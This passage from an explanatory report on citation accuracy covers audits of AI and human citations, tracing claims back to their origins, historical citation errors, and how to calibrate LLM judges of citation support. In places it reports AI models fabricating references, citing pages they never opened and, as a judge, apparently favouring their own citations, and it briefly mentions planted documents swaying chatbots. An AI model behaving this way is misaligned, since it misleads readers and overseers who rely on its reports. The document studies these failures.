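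| Citations | No support | Not fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written articles, judged by the cited authors | 8.1% | 37.6% |
| AI answers, judged by Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.6% | About 39% |
| AI answers, judged by GLM-5.1 | 15.9% | 62.6% |

The AI systems did only slightly worse than human authors when Claude Opus 4.7 was the judge, but much worse when GLM-5.1 was. The difference between the two judges is larger than the difference between the human-written articles and the AI answers under the more lenient judge, so these data can't show how far behind the AI systems are, or even that they are behind.

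Other differences would remain even with a perfect judge. The human-written articles had been through co-authors, editors and usually reviewers, while the AI answers were unedited first drafts. The AI systems had to answer deliberately hard questions, but the human writers chose their own subjects. Many medical studies also count secondary quotations as errors, while a model judge that looks only at the cited page would normally accept them.

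Research on summarising, a related task, offers some direct evidence. In a 2025 study described by Singha Roy and colleagues, Peters and Chin-Yee collected about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten language models. The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise beyond the source. Unlike the citation audits, this study compares people and models on the same kind of work, but the models are now old and each summary had only one source to represent.

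A fair test would give people and AI systems the same questions and editing time, mix their answers, and have specialists check the citations without knowing who wrote each answer. Until someone runs such a test, the most reasonable guess is that AI reports based on open web searches misreport their sources more often than published research does. Even the best model in Onweller and colleagues' audit failed 23% of its fact checks, and the human readers at Wiki Education found failures in most of the articles they examined. For AI answers based on medical databases, the gap may be small.

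## Tracing a claim to its origin, and how citation errors spread

A cited source can support a claim without containing any evidence for it, because its author may have taken the claim from somewhere else. Such secondary quotations make up about 5% of quotations in medical articles. To find the evidence, a checker has to follow the claim back:

1. Open the cited work and find the passage that supports the claim.
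2. See whether the passage reports the work's own data or relies on another source.
3. If it relies on another source, open that one and repeat the first two steps. Copy the wording each time, so that any change between documents is easy to see.
4. Stop at the original data or at a dead end, and record which it was. A dead end is a work that gives no source, does not mention the claim or is impossible to find.
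5. Look on the publisher's page of each work for corrections, retractions and editors' notes.
6. Search for other studies that tested the same claim.

For the second step, where the passage appears in the paper is a good clue. Introductions mostly describe other people's work, and results sections mostly describe the authors' own. A claim in a review article usually comes from an earlier source, although a meta-analysis is the origin of any average it calculates.

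Some claims are hard to trace even at the first step. In a 2025 speech, Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, said a recent study had found that 17% of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the cited paper. *The handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought* (Schneider, 2025) quotes the speech and links to the meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas, which covers only medicine. The survey of cited authors by Wakeling and colleagues covers many disciplines, and its figure also rounds to 17%. Thorp could have meant either study, and a reader who wants to apply the figure to physics needs to know which.

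The fifth step is easy to skip because publishers usually leave a retracted paper online and add a notice to its page. PDFs saved before the retraction don't have the notice, and neither do later articles that cite the paper. If a journal retracts a trial, a review that relied on it may look as sound as before. The checker should stop counting the trial as evidence, but the claim may still be true if other studies support it. Citing a retracted paper is not always an error, since an author may be discussing the retraction.

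Software could do more of this work if papers recorded where each claim came from. *Micropublications* proposes a data format that would link a claim through its citations to the underlying data and methods. Without such links, a checker has to open the documents one by one.

### References copied from other papers

Errors can spread when authors copy references from other papers without reading the works cited. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated how often this happens by studying misprints in citations to a 1973 physics paper. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 had a wrong volume, page or year, but these included only 45 different misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times.

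If a writer gets one digit of a four-digit page number wrong, another writer is unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. The obvious explanation is that most of the 78 copied the reference from an earlier paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury used the repeats to estimate how often people copy references in general:

- The 45 misprints account for 196 citations, so 151 citations repeated an earlier misprint. On average, each misprint had about 3.4 copies (151 / 45).
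- People who copy a reference don't know whether it contains a misprint, so a correct reference should have about as many copies.
- If each reference taken from the original paper has 3.4 copies, the share taken from the original is 1 / (1 + 3.4), or 23%.

This equals the number of different misprints divided by the total (45 / 196). A small correction for new misprints that people make while copying lowers the share to 22%.

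In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury repeated the analysis for 12 well-known papers and got shares between 11% and 58%. In computer simulations, a single share of about 20% fitted all 12 papers well, with a 95% probability that the share was below 34%. They concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations from other reference lists.

They also tested some objections. Authors sometimes repeat their own misprints, and allowing for this raised the share taken from the original 1973 paper from 23% to 29%. Some misprints are more likely than others, but even one with a probability of 1 in 50 should have appeared about four times among the 196, far fewer than 78. The citation database had introduced some of the errors, since 16 of the 88 misprinted citations they checked were correct in the citing articles.

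The more serious objection is that copying a reference does not prove that the writer never read the paper. A physicist could study a paper closely and, years later, take its page number from a colleague's reference list. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) concede that they cannot rigorously prove that people who copy references have not read the papers, but they consider non-reading the simplest explanation. They had argued earlier that, before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, but this is true only for someone who still had the original at hand.

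Their definition of a reader also causes an error in the other direction, because it includes anyone who took the citation details from the original or a trusted database, even if they never opened the paper. The evidence for widespread copying is strong, at least for famous papers of that period, but the popular summary that only 20% of citing authors read the original goes too far.

*A mathematical theory of citing* offers further support from papers on arXiv, where the number of times people read a paper and the number of times they cite it are only moderately correlated (about 0.45). This is weak evidence because most readers of a paper never cite it, so the correlation could be moderate even if every citing author had read every source they cited.

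In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) surveyed 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their references. Authors said that 54% of the references had little or no influence on their research choices. They also knew the references they had found while drafting the paper about one point less well, on a five-point scale, than those they had known before the project began.

The survey can't show how many references went unread, because the lowest available answer was familiarity with the main findings only, which an author could get from an abstract or another paper. Only about 15% of the invited authors finished the survey, and those who had read their sources may have been more willing to answer. Still, authors reported knowing highly cited papers slightly better than obscure ones, which fits the idea that some people who copy the reference to a famous paper do know what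 is in it.

For a support check, copied content matters more than copied page numbers. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study in which Hoerman and Nowicke examined quotations of a passage by the philosopher Ortega. Cole and Cole had introduced three distortions when they quoted it. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. Seven papers is a small sample, but six are unlikely to have made the same three changes independently.

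Even advice on accurate references has been misquoted. Katherine Frost Bruner, a former editorial assistant at the American Psychological Association, wrote that an inaccurate reference stands in print as "a monument to the writer's carelessness". According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), the researcher Ole Bjørn Rekdal found that most authors who quoted Bruner on this subject got the passage wrong.

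### How a hypothesis became a fact

Errors can also spread when authors choose which studies to cite. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced one belief through the medical literature. Beta-amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that muscle fibres also produce it, and that it injures them, in a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected every statement of this belief in English-language papers indexed in PubMed up to October 2007, which gave him a network of 242 papers joined by 675 citations. Of those citations, 636 supported the belief, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

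The experimental evidence was much less one-sided. Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, reported finding the protein or related molecules in the muscle fibres of patients. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of them, from other laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibres, and the other seven had at most five each, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

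Two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four famous ones. These two showed that some of the molecules also appear in other muscle diseases, which makes the molecules less likely to be the specific cause of this one. One of the two was never cited again in this context by the laboratory's members, although they made 104 citations to other experimental papers about the protein.

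Authors also misreported what the cited papers contained. One of the critical papers had found no protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirming the belief. In another case, an experimental paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the claim that the deposits appear before other damage, and left out the "may". Greenberg found 27 papers that made some version of this claim, with 37 citations to support it. Nine of those citations led to papers that contained nothing about timing.

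Review articles then made the belief look better supported than it was. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of citations linking one paper to the next, and found that 95% passed through four reviews by a single research group. A reader who followed the citations in one of these reviews would probably have found the experiments that supported the belief and missed those that cast doubt on it.

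Greenberg found 220,553 supportive citation paths and 28 critical ones, a ratio of nearly 8,000 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the imbalance because each new citation to a well-connected review adds many paths at once. The ratio of supportive to critical citations, about 30 to 1, is easier to interpret.

The belief also helped researchers get money. Greenberg obtained nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and eight of them cited the evidence selectively or presented claims that their sources did not establish.

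Some of this may have been unintentional. Many authors may never have heard of the critical papers, since no review mentioned them, and Greenberg suggests that researchers have less to write about a negative result. The study covers only one belief, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. Greenberg did most of the classification alone, although a second researcher checked 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data. The study examined how the belief came to look established, not whether it is true.

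### How a condition disappeared

In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients.

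This conclusion applies only to hospital patients with no history of addiction. The letter also contains no information on how long patients took the drugs, how addiction was identified, or whether anyone followed up with the patients after they went home. It is therefore very weak evidence about people who take opioids at home for months.

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 articles that had cited the 1980 letter by March 2017. Eleven other letters from the same journal and period had a median of 11 citations. Citations of the 1980 letter rose noticeably after OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, came on the market in 1995. Two reviewers independently assessed each article and found that 439 (72.2%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's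 patients had been in hospital.

At least 322 of the 608 articles (439 + 491 − 608), more than half, both used the letter as evidence and left out the hospital setting. The omission might be harmless in an article that cites the letter for some other reason. Some authors also exaggerated the finding. One wrote, in a citation that CBS News quotes, that patients in pain with no history of drug abuse are "literally at no risk for addiction", although the letter had reported only that addiction was rare.

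Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. In *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) consider it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on patient care. They see it as one example of how drug companies and others influenced doctors. The citation counts can't settle this, because they don't measure what doctors prescribed.

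The case also shows why the procedure should include checking for editors' notes. Nobody retracted the letter, and its numbers may well be right. But in 2017 the journal added a note warning that other authors had cited it "heavily and uncritically". Someone working from an old copy would miss the note.

### The spinach story

Sometimes a citation trail ends without reaching any evidence. According to a popular story about why people believe spinach is rich in iron, a nineteenth-century chemist misplaced a decimal point and reported ten times spinach's true iron content, and German chemists discovered the mistake in the 1930s. Lusk's *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?* reproduces the citation that made Rekdal curious. K. Sune Larsson had told a version of the story in a medical journal in 1995, citing a 1981 article by Hamblin.

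Hamblin's article tells the story, so Larsson's citation passes a support check, but Hamblin gave no source. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's account of Rekdal's findings, the citations lead back to neither the original analysis nor its correction, and the names of the German chemists change between versions. In *Spinach Iron and Popeye* (2010), the criminologist Mike Sutton had already challenged both the story and the belief that Popeye's creator chose spinach for its iron; in the comic strip, Popeye recommends it for vitamin A.

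The wrong number could also have come from a simpler mistake than a misplaced decimal point. *Dietetic Notes* (1908) lists 40 mg of iron per 100 g of dried spinach and warns readers to allow for the water in food. Fresh spinach is about nine-tenths water, so the same measurement corresponds to roughly 4 mg per 100 g of fresh leaves. Anyone who copied the figure but left out the word "dried" would have overstated the iron content tenfold. The table does not prove that spinach got its reputation this way.

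The correction of the story also needed some correction. *The wrong old narrative* reports that a 1939 article in *Science* did contain a misplaced decimal point in an iron measurement, but for dried peas and beans. It suggests that the researcher Arnold Bender later confused these with spinach and started the story in the 1970s. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody can now check what Bender remembered.

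### What each check would have caught

All the documents cited in these examples are real, so an existence check would have passed at every step. A support check would have caught some of the errors but not all of them:

| Claim and the work cited for it | Existence check | Support check | What tracing the claim finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, 1980 letter | Passes | Fails | Data on hospital patients only |
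| Deposits in muscle appear before other damage, experimental paper | Passes | Fails | Only a suggestion that they may be an early change |
| A misplaced decimal point exaggerated the iron in spinach, Hamblin | Passes | Passes | No source and no data |
| Muscle fibres in inclusion body myositis contain beta-amyloid, one of the four influential papers | Passes | Passes | Real data, but six other papers weaken or contradict the belief |

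The error in the last row is the hardest to catch. A checker could trace the claim correctly to a real experiment and still be misled, because the citations don't lead to the papers with evidence against it. Only the sixth step, the search for other studies, would find them. The search should use the subject of the claim ("amyloid" and "inclusion body myositis") instead of its wording, since a paper that found no protein may describe its result differently.

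### Fabricated references that indexes now list

A document that does not exist can also pass an existence check. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, without having a copy or a publisher's record. If a published paper cites a fabricated work, that work's title can therefore turn up in a search.

Zhao and colleagues searched Google Scholar for references that matched no known publication and found a growing number of them. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied. Few safeguards keep these references out of the index. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, and most of those in preprints remain when the preprints are published in journals. The highest-impact journals had clearly lower rates of fabricated references, but impact made little difference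 across the broad middle range.

Zhao and colleagues document the growth of these entries but do not follow individual references from paper to paper, so their counts do not show how the same title came to appear in several papers. Later authors may have copied it from earlier ones, as physicists copied the wrong page number, or language models may have generated the same plausible fake title for several authors separately.

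A checker should count a reference as found only after locating the document itself, a publisher's record of it or a library's catalogue entry for it. Ten papers that cite the same title don't independently confirm that it exists, because all ten may repeat the same mistake.

### Whether AI systems repeat old errors

Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn today's fabricated references, because developers train them on the open-access papers where those references appear. The concern is reasonable, but they did not test it. A title that appears once among millions of references may have little effect on a model, and is less likely to influence it than a claim that hundreds of papers repeat.

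The bixonimania experiment comes closer to a direct test, since a few planted documents were enough to influence chatbots' answers. But bixonimania was a new word, with no accurate sources to contradict the false ones, so the experiment can't show how often models repeat ordinary errors on subjects with a large literature.

A model with web search can repeat an old error that it didn't learn in training. If it cites a review that misreports a trial, the citation passes a support check because the review does make the claim. The risk is probably greater for errors that nobody has pointed out than for famous ones such as the misuse of the 1980 letter, since a search can now also find the articles that criticise that misuse.

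AI systems may also make a few well-known papers even more dominant. Zhao and colleagues found that the valid references in papers with fabricated citations tended to be to work by more productive and more highly cited researchers than those in similar papers without fabricated citations. If language models suggested many of these valid references, they could strengthen the pattern that Greenberg found, in which a few influential papers drew attention away from contrary evidence. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and researchers whose papers contained fabricated citations may have preferred famous work anyway.

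A research agent could in principle follow the tracing procedure itself, since its work involves opening documents and reading their references. But the models that Singha Roy and colleagues audited often cited pages they had not opened, and a short extract from a search tool would rarely show where a page got its claim.

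## Using AI models to check support

An AI model can compare thousands of claims with their sources in the time a person needs for a few. But the model makes mistakes, and these affect any error rate calculated from its judgments. Before relying on such a rate, or on a single flag, a reader needs to know how often the model flags supported claims and how often it misses unsupported ones.

### How an automated check works

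Most systems follow five steps, which resemble a check by hand:

1. Extract each claim from the text, together with its citation.
2. Fetch the cited document and convert it to plain text.
3. Select the passages most likely to bear on the claim, unless the judge can read the whole document.
4. Give the claim and the passages to a model judge, and ask for a verdict with evidence.
5. Add up the verdicts for each answer, report or system.

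In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models to assess medical trials for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or conduct that could distort the result. They then checked whether each trial's report supported the model's explanation. A program cut the reports into overlapping chunks of 1,400 characters and ranked them with BM25, a search formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. GPT-5 read the top five chunks and chose one of four verdicts: supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope. It also had to give an exact quotation and a one-sentence reason.

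A quotation from the source is useful because software can confirm that it appears there and a person can read it in seconds. However, a genuine quotation may still not support the claim.

When Liang and colleagues sorted the risk judgments into two broad categories, the models matched human reviewers 90–98% of the time, but the judge found support for only 60–65% of the models' answers. Neither figure measures the judge's accuracy. Some of its "not found" verdicts may be unfair because risk-of-bias questions often concern something a report leaves out, and five chunks can't show that it is missing from the whole report.

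### How well judges agree with people

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes how the SourceCheckup project tested its judge, GPT-4. Doctors reviewed hundreds of statements and their sources, and GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. Some of the errors the project found were subtle, such as an answer that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator when its source covered only biphasic ones, which use lower currents.

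The comparison with doctors makes the model look better than it is, because a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one doctor's verdicts. Suppose each doctor is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two doctors then agree 82% of the time, while the majority verdict of three is right 97% of the time. A model that is right only 85% of the time would agree with that majority in about 83% of cases, so it would seem more accurate than the doctors even though it is less accurate than each of them.

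Other studies report very different levels of agreement. Two of the highest are from *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), in which an expert audited a judge's verdicts on Chinese legal citations, and *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which compared GPT-4o mini with the majority view of three annotators.

| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Verified Misguidance* | Five ways of classifying AI citations | Kappa 0.79–0.88 |
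| *LegalCiteTrust* | Whether a legal source exists, says what the report claims and applies to the case | Kappa 0.82 |
| *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* | Whether a web page supports a claim (eight judges) | Kappa 0.58–0.70 |
| Jeong | Whether an abstract supports a claim (two judges) | Kappa 0.29 and 0.51 |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Whether sources fully support a claim | 69% of verdicts |

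AI judges seem to agree best with people on questions where people agree with one another. The annotators for *Verified Misguidance* agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of at least 0.81. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, agreement rose from 69% to 75% after the researchers left out one system whose claims were hard to interpret.

How researchers collect human labels also matters. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, six models gave verdicts, which a human reviewer then examined and corrected. The verdicts may have influenced the reviewer, and two of those models were also among the eight judges being tested, so the kappas of 0.58 to 0.70 may be too high.

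Jeong's two judges, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, agreed well with each other (kappa 0.755) but much less with the non-expert human reader. Each judge flagged five of the six citations the reader called unsupported, so nearly all disagreements were about citations the reader had accepted. In simple percentages, the judges agreed with the reader on 72% and 86% of the 50 citations.

The kappas for the human reader are not directly comparable with the 0.755, because the 50 citations were chosen to include many on which the judges disagreed. Still, two model judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

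### Finding the bad citations

An AI model used to check citations can reliably recognise accurate ones and still miss most of the inaccurate ones. Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, showed that OpenAI's GPT models could detect erroneous citations without special training. But *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, published the same year, found that GPT-4 recognised 90% of accurate citations and only a few of the inaccurate ones.

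Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, compared two ways of using Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the first, the model received the citing paragraph and the whole cited article. In the second, software first picked the article's five most relevant sentences. Both methods gave the right verdict 69% of the time, but the first caught 55 of the 220 erroneous citations (25%) and the second caught 113 (51%). Since their accuracy was the same, the second method must have raised about 58 more false alarms.

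Sarol and colleagues then applied the second method to 2,898 citations of 100 highly cited papers. It flagged 34% of the citations, including at least one for 98 of the papers. False flags alone could account for most of those 98. Each paper had about 29 citations in the sample, so a method that wrongly flagged 10% of accurate citations would flag at least one for about 95 of the papers, even if every citation were accurate.

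Newer judges do much better, at least with planted errors. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, researchers altered claims in 19 ways, such as changing "infinite" to "finite" in a definition of the Taylor series. The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the crudest. Their main fault was rejecting 18% to 47% of good citations. Real errors may be harder to catch, since planted ones are designed to contradict the source.

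### How strictness changes the result

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five judges on the same AI answers. The measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending only on the judge. The table shows the five judges' results on 208 scientific claims from SciFact, a test set with human labels.

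| Judge | Bad citations flagged (sensitivity) | Good citations passed (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 90% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 46% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 30% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 25% |

Sensitivity is the share of bad citations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good ones that it passes. Some papers, including this one, treat a supported citation as the positive result, which swaps the two terms.

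The AI judges differ mainly in how much evidence they require. When Goo and colleagues adjusted three of them to catch the same share of bad citations, the judges raised similar numbers of false alarms but still flagged different citations. In 300 sentences from AI answers, one judge accepted 60–80% of the citations that another flagged.

Changing the prompt can also make a judge stricter. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to check statements about cancer treatment against clinical guidelines. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised sensitivity from 44% to 78%, but the share of flags that were correct fell from 95% to 61%. The 78% was an overestimate, because the researchers had chosen the prompt using those same questions. On three other sets, sensitivity was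 between 46% and 52%.

### Where automated checks go wrong

Some failures happen during claim extraction, before the judge assesses anything. In Jeong's audit, a bug reduced about 11% of the extracted claims to fragments of references, which contained no claim to assess. The judge tended to label these "unsupported". If it had always done so, the measured rate of unsupported claims would have been about 25% instead of the corrected 15.9%. Reading a few dozen claims exactly as the judge receives them would reveal this kind of fault.

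Selecting passages can also remove the evidence. In one of Goo and colleagues' tests, BM25 ranked the right passage among its top five 87% of the time, so a perfect judge that read only those five would reject 13% of well-supported claims. The search in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* did worse, since its top 20 sentences included only about 55% of those that human readers had marked as relevant. Cutting off long passages can remove evidence too, and Goo and colleagues warn that it can inflate the unsupported rate severalfold. A "not found" verdict that changes to "supported" when the judge reads the full text is a sign of either problem.

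The same comparison shows whether reading only abstracts changes the result. Jeong's rate hardly changed when the judge read full texts instead of abstracts, but that test covered 149 citations, so the true full-text rate could be between about 11% and 23%.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, compared three ways of adding full text to the abstract. Adding the sentences most similar to the abstract worked better than adding the entire article or the sentences most similar to the claim. But most of their examples came from SciFact, which pairs each claim with an abstract, so the test favours evidence that resembles an abstract.

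A paywall may leave the judge with only an abstract, a login page or nothing. If the prompt treats unverifiable facts as unsupported, as in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, an unreadable page counts as a bad citation. Very short texts, or identical texts from different links, are signs of this problem. Adding the "no access" verdict used in manual checks solves it, although excluding those sources can make the sample less representative. Liang and colleagues could use only the 97 of 113 trials that had complete data and an accessible report.

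LLM judges can also rely on incomplete records. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave judges a publisher's list of replacements and asked whether cited documents were still in force. With a correct list, the judges did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted entries, the judges caught markedly fewer of the affected documents than they had from the texts alone, and they usually did not mention any conflict. Warning the judges that the list was unverified or incomplete largely fixed this for three of the four, but it also brought back the false alarms they had raised with only the texts.

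Failures are hardest to see when the judge shares them with the model that wrote the text. GLM-5.1 was both a writer and a judge in Jeong's audit. It was stricter than Opus 4.7 on the other two models' citations but more lenient on its own. Favouritism would produce this pattern, although the two judges differed by only about eight of GLM-5.1's own citations.

A judge from another company reduces this risk but does not remove it. Two unrelated models may both mark a true claim as supported because it appeared in their training data, even though the source never mentions it. Comparing the models can't reveal this mistake, but checking their answers against human labels can. Planted tests can also reveal it, such as true statements cited to real papers that cover related subjects but don't contain those statements.

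### Why most flags can be wrong

As with detectors of fabricated references, most of a judge's flags can be false alarms when errors are uncommon. Assume that 8% of citations are bad, and that the judge is right 90% of the time on both good and bad ones. These figures are assumptions for illustration. Out of 1,000 citations:

- 80 are bad, and the judge flags 72 of them.
- 920 are good, and the judge wrongly flags 92 of them.
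- The judge therefore flags 164 citations, of which 72 (44%) are bad.

More than half of the flags are wrong. Passes are more reliable here, because only 8 of the 836 citations the judge passes (about 1%) are bad.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few errors. If the judge caught every bad citation but still flagged 10% of good ones, 47% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 90% of bad citations but flagged only 1% of good ones, 89% would be correct.

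### Correcting a measured rate

The share of citations that a judge flags is not the share that are bad, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It starts from the two sources of flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

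Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Jeong's first judge flagged 15.9% of citations. If its sensitivity were 90% and its specificity 95%, the true rate would be (0.159 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 12.8%. Both values are assumptions because medical experts have not yet tested this judge. The table shows how much they affect the estimate.

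| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True rate if the judge flags 15.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 12.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 7.4% |
| 70% | 95% | 16.8% |

Specificity has the larger effect here. Lowering it from 99% to 90% more than halves the estimate.

The correction is also unreliable for weak judges. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a small number. The method that Sarol and colleagues used had a sensitivity of 51% and flagged 34% of citations. The true rate would be about 34% if the method's specificity were 75%, 44% if it were 80%, and 52% if it were 85%.

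If a judge misses most errors, its flag rate can be low even when many citations are bad. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that handle transactions. If a judge catches one bad citation in five and never raises a false alarm, a flag rate of 2% means that 10% of citations are bad.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change from one set of texts to another. The strictest of Goo and colleagues' judges wrongly rejected 75% of good citations on SciFact, but flagged at most 18% of all citations in the AI answers. With its SciFact error rates, it would have flagged at least 75% of them, and putting those rates into the formula gives an impossible true rate of about −260%. The judge's error rates clearly differed between the two sets, so accuracy figures from a public test can be useless for correcting a rate measured elsewhere.

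### Calibrating a judge

The safest way to find a judge's error rates is to check some of its verdicts by hand, using the same kind of text and sources:

1. Fix the judge, the prompt and the way of selecting passages.
2. Run the judge on all the citations.
3. Draw random samples from those it flagged and those it passed.
4. Have people check both samples against the full sources without seeing the judge's verdicts.
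5. Scale the results up to the whole set, and calculate the true rate, sensitivity and specificity.

In an invented example, an AI judge flags 160 of 1,000 citations. People check 100 of the flagged citations and find 60 bad, then check 100 of the 840 that passed and find 3 bad. This suggests that about 96 of the flagged citations are bad (60% of 160) and about 25 of the others are (3% of 840), for a total of 121, or about 12% of all citations. The judge caught 96 of the 121 bad citations, a sensitivity of 79%, and correctly passed 815 of the 879 good ones, a specificity of 93%.

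The fifth step is easy to get wrong because the combined sample of 200 includes most of the flagged citations but only a small share of the others, so it under-represents the errors that the judge missed. The judge flagged 60 of the 63 bad citations in the sample, but that 95% overstates its true sensitivity.

Those missed errors are also the main source of uncertainty. Finding 3 bad citations in 100 is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 8%, which alone puts the total between roughly 10% and 17%. A report should give a range like this instead of a single corrected figure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar comments in peer reviews, and measured the judge's sensitivity on 70 pairs and its specificity on 94. The final ranges include the uncertainty in both measurements and the variation between papers.

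*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an alternative that avoids dividing by a small number. Its simplest form starts with the error rate that people find in a random sample, then adds the judge's flag rate for the whole set minus its flag rate for the sample. If people find that 12% of the sample is bad, and the judge flags 18% of the sample but only 16% of the whole set, the estimate is 10%. The full method, called PPI++, gives this adjustment less weight when the judge's verdicts are less informative.

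A check calibrated on one set of citations may not be accurate on another, so each new model, subject or type of source needs a new hand-checked sample. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* accepted any citation that its automated check marked as real, with no further review. That rule had worked on earlier data but failed on the new collection.

### When to send a case to a person

Disagreement between AI judges is a good reason to ask a person. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, the six models that helped with the labels disagreed about support for 115 of 624 citations (18%). On those 115, individual models matched the human reviewer's decision only 43% to 67% of the time, so relying on the best model would not have resolved the disagreements.

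A person should also check verdicts of "contradicted". In *LLMpedia* (2026), people reviewed 99 verdicts on claims in AI-written encyclopedia articles, 33 each of "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". They counted only 24 claims as refuted, compared with the judge's 33, and often disagreed with the judge about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just failed to mention it. A person should also take over when the evidence is in a figure, the document is behind a paywall, or the judge's quotation does not appear in the source.

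If the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, the user can set a threshold for human review. Goo and colleagues set it using citations that people have already identified as bad. To aim for catching 90% of bad citations with 99 known examples, the user ranks the examples by score, from least to most supported, and uses the 90th score as the threshold. A person then reviews every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

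This method guarantees the target on average only if new bad citations resemble those used to set the threshold. When Goo and colleagues set the threshold using irrelevant passages, which are easy to reject, the system caught only 37% of more realistic errors instead of 90%. Resetting the threshold with realistic examples restored the target but left more citations to review. The researchers advise against relying on their system alone where safety is at stake, and say experts should still review the flagged sentences.

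## Deciding which citations to check, and how many

Existence checks are cheap enough to run on every citation, but they remove few of the bad ones. In Jeong's audit of AI answers to biomedical questions, 0.7% of citations were fabricated, and 15.9% of the real ones did not support their claims. At those rates, 1,000 citations would include:

- 7 fabricated citations, which leaves 993 real ones
- 158 real citations that do not support their claims (15.9% of 993)
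- 165 defective citations in total, or 16.5%

An existence check catches the 7 citations whose sources don't exist, about 4% of the defects. Of the citations that pass, 15.9% are still unsupported, so passing raises the chance that a citation is sound only from 83.5% to 84.1%. An identity check would catch some of the 158 unsupported citations, such as the eye study cited for vaccine efficacy, but Jeong doesn't say how many.

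The 4% is an average over three models. GLM-5.1 invented about 15% of its identifiers, and 57% of its real citations were unsupported, so an existence check would catch about a quarter of its defects. Jeong also mentions a study of mathematical writing in which about 54% of references were fabricated. An existence check would catch at least 54% of the defects in that case, even if none of the real references supported their claims.

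GLM-5.1 had the highest rate of both problems. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a fabricated reference is still a good reason to check more of the citations around it.

### What a check costs

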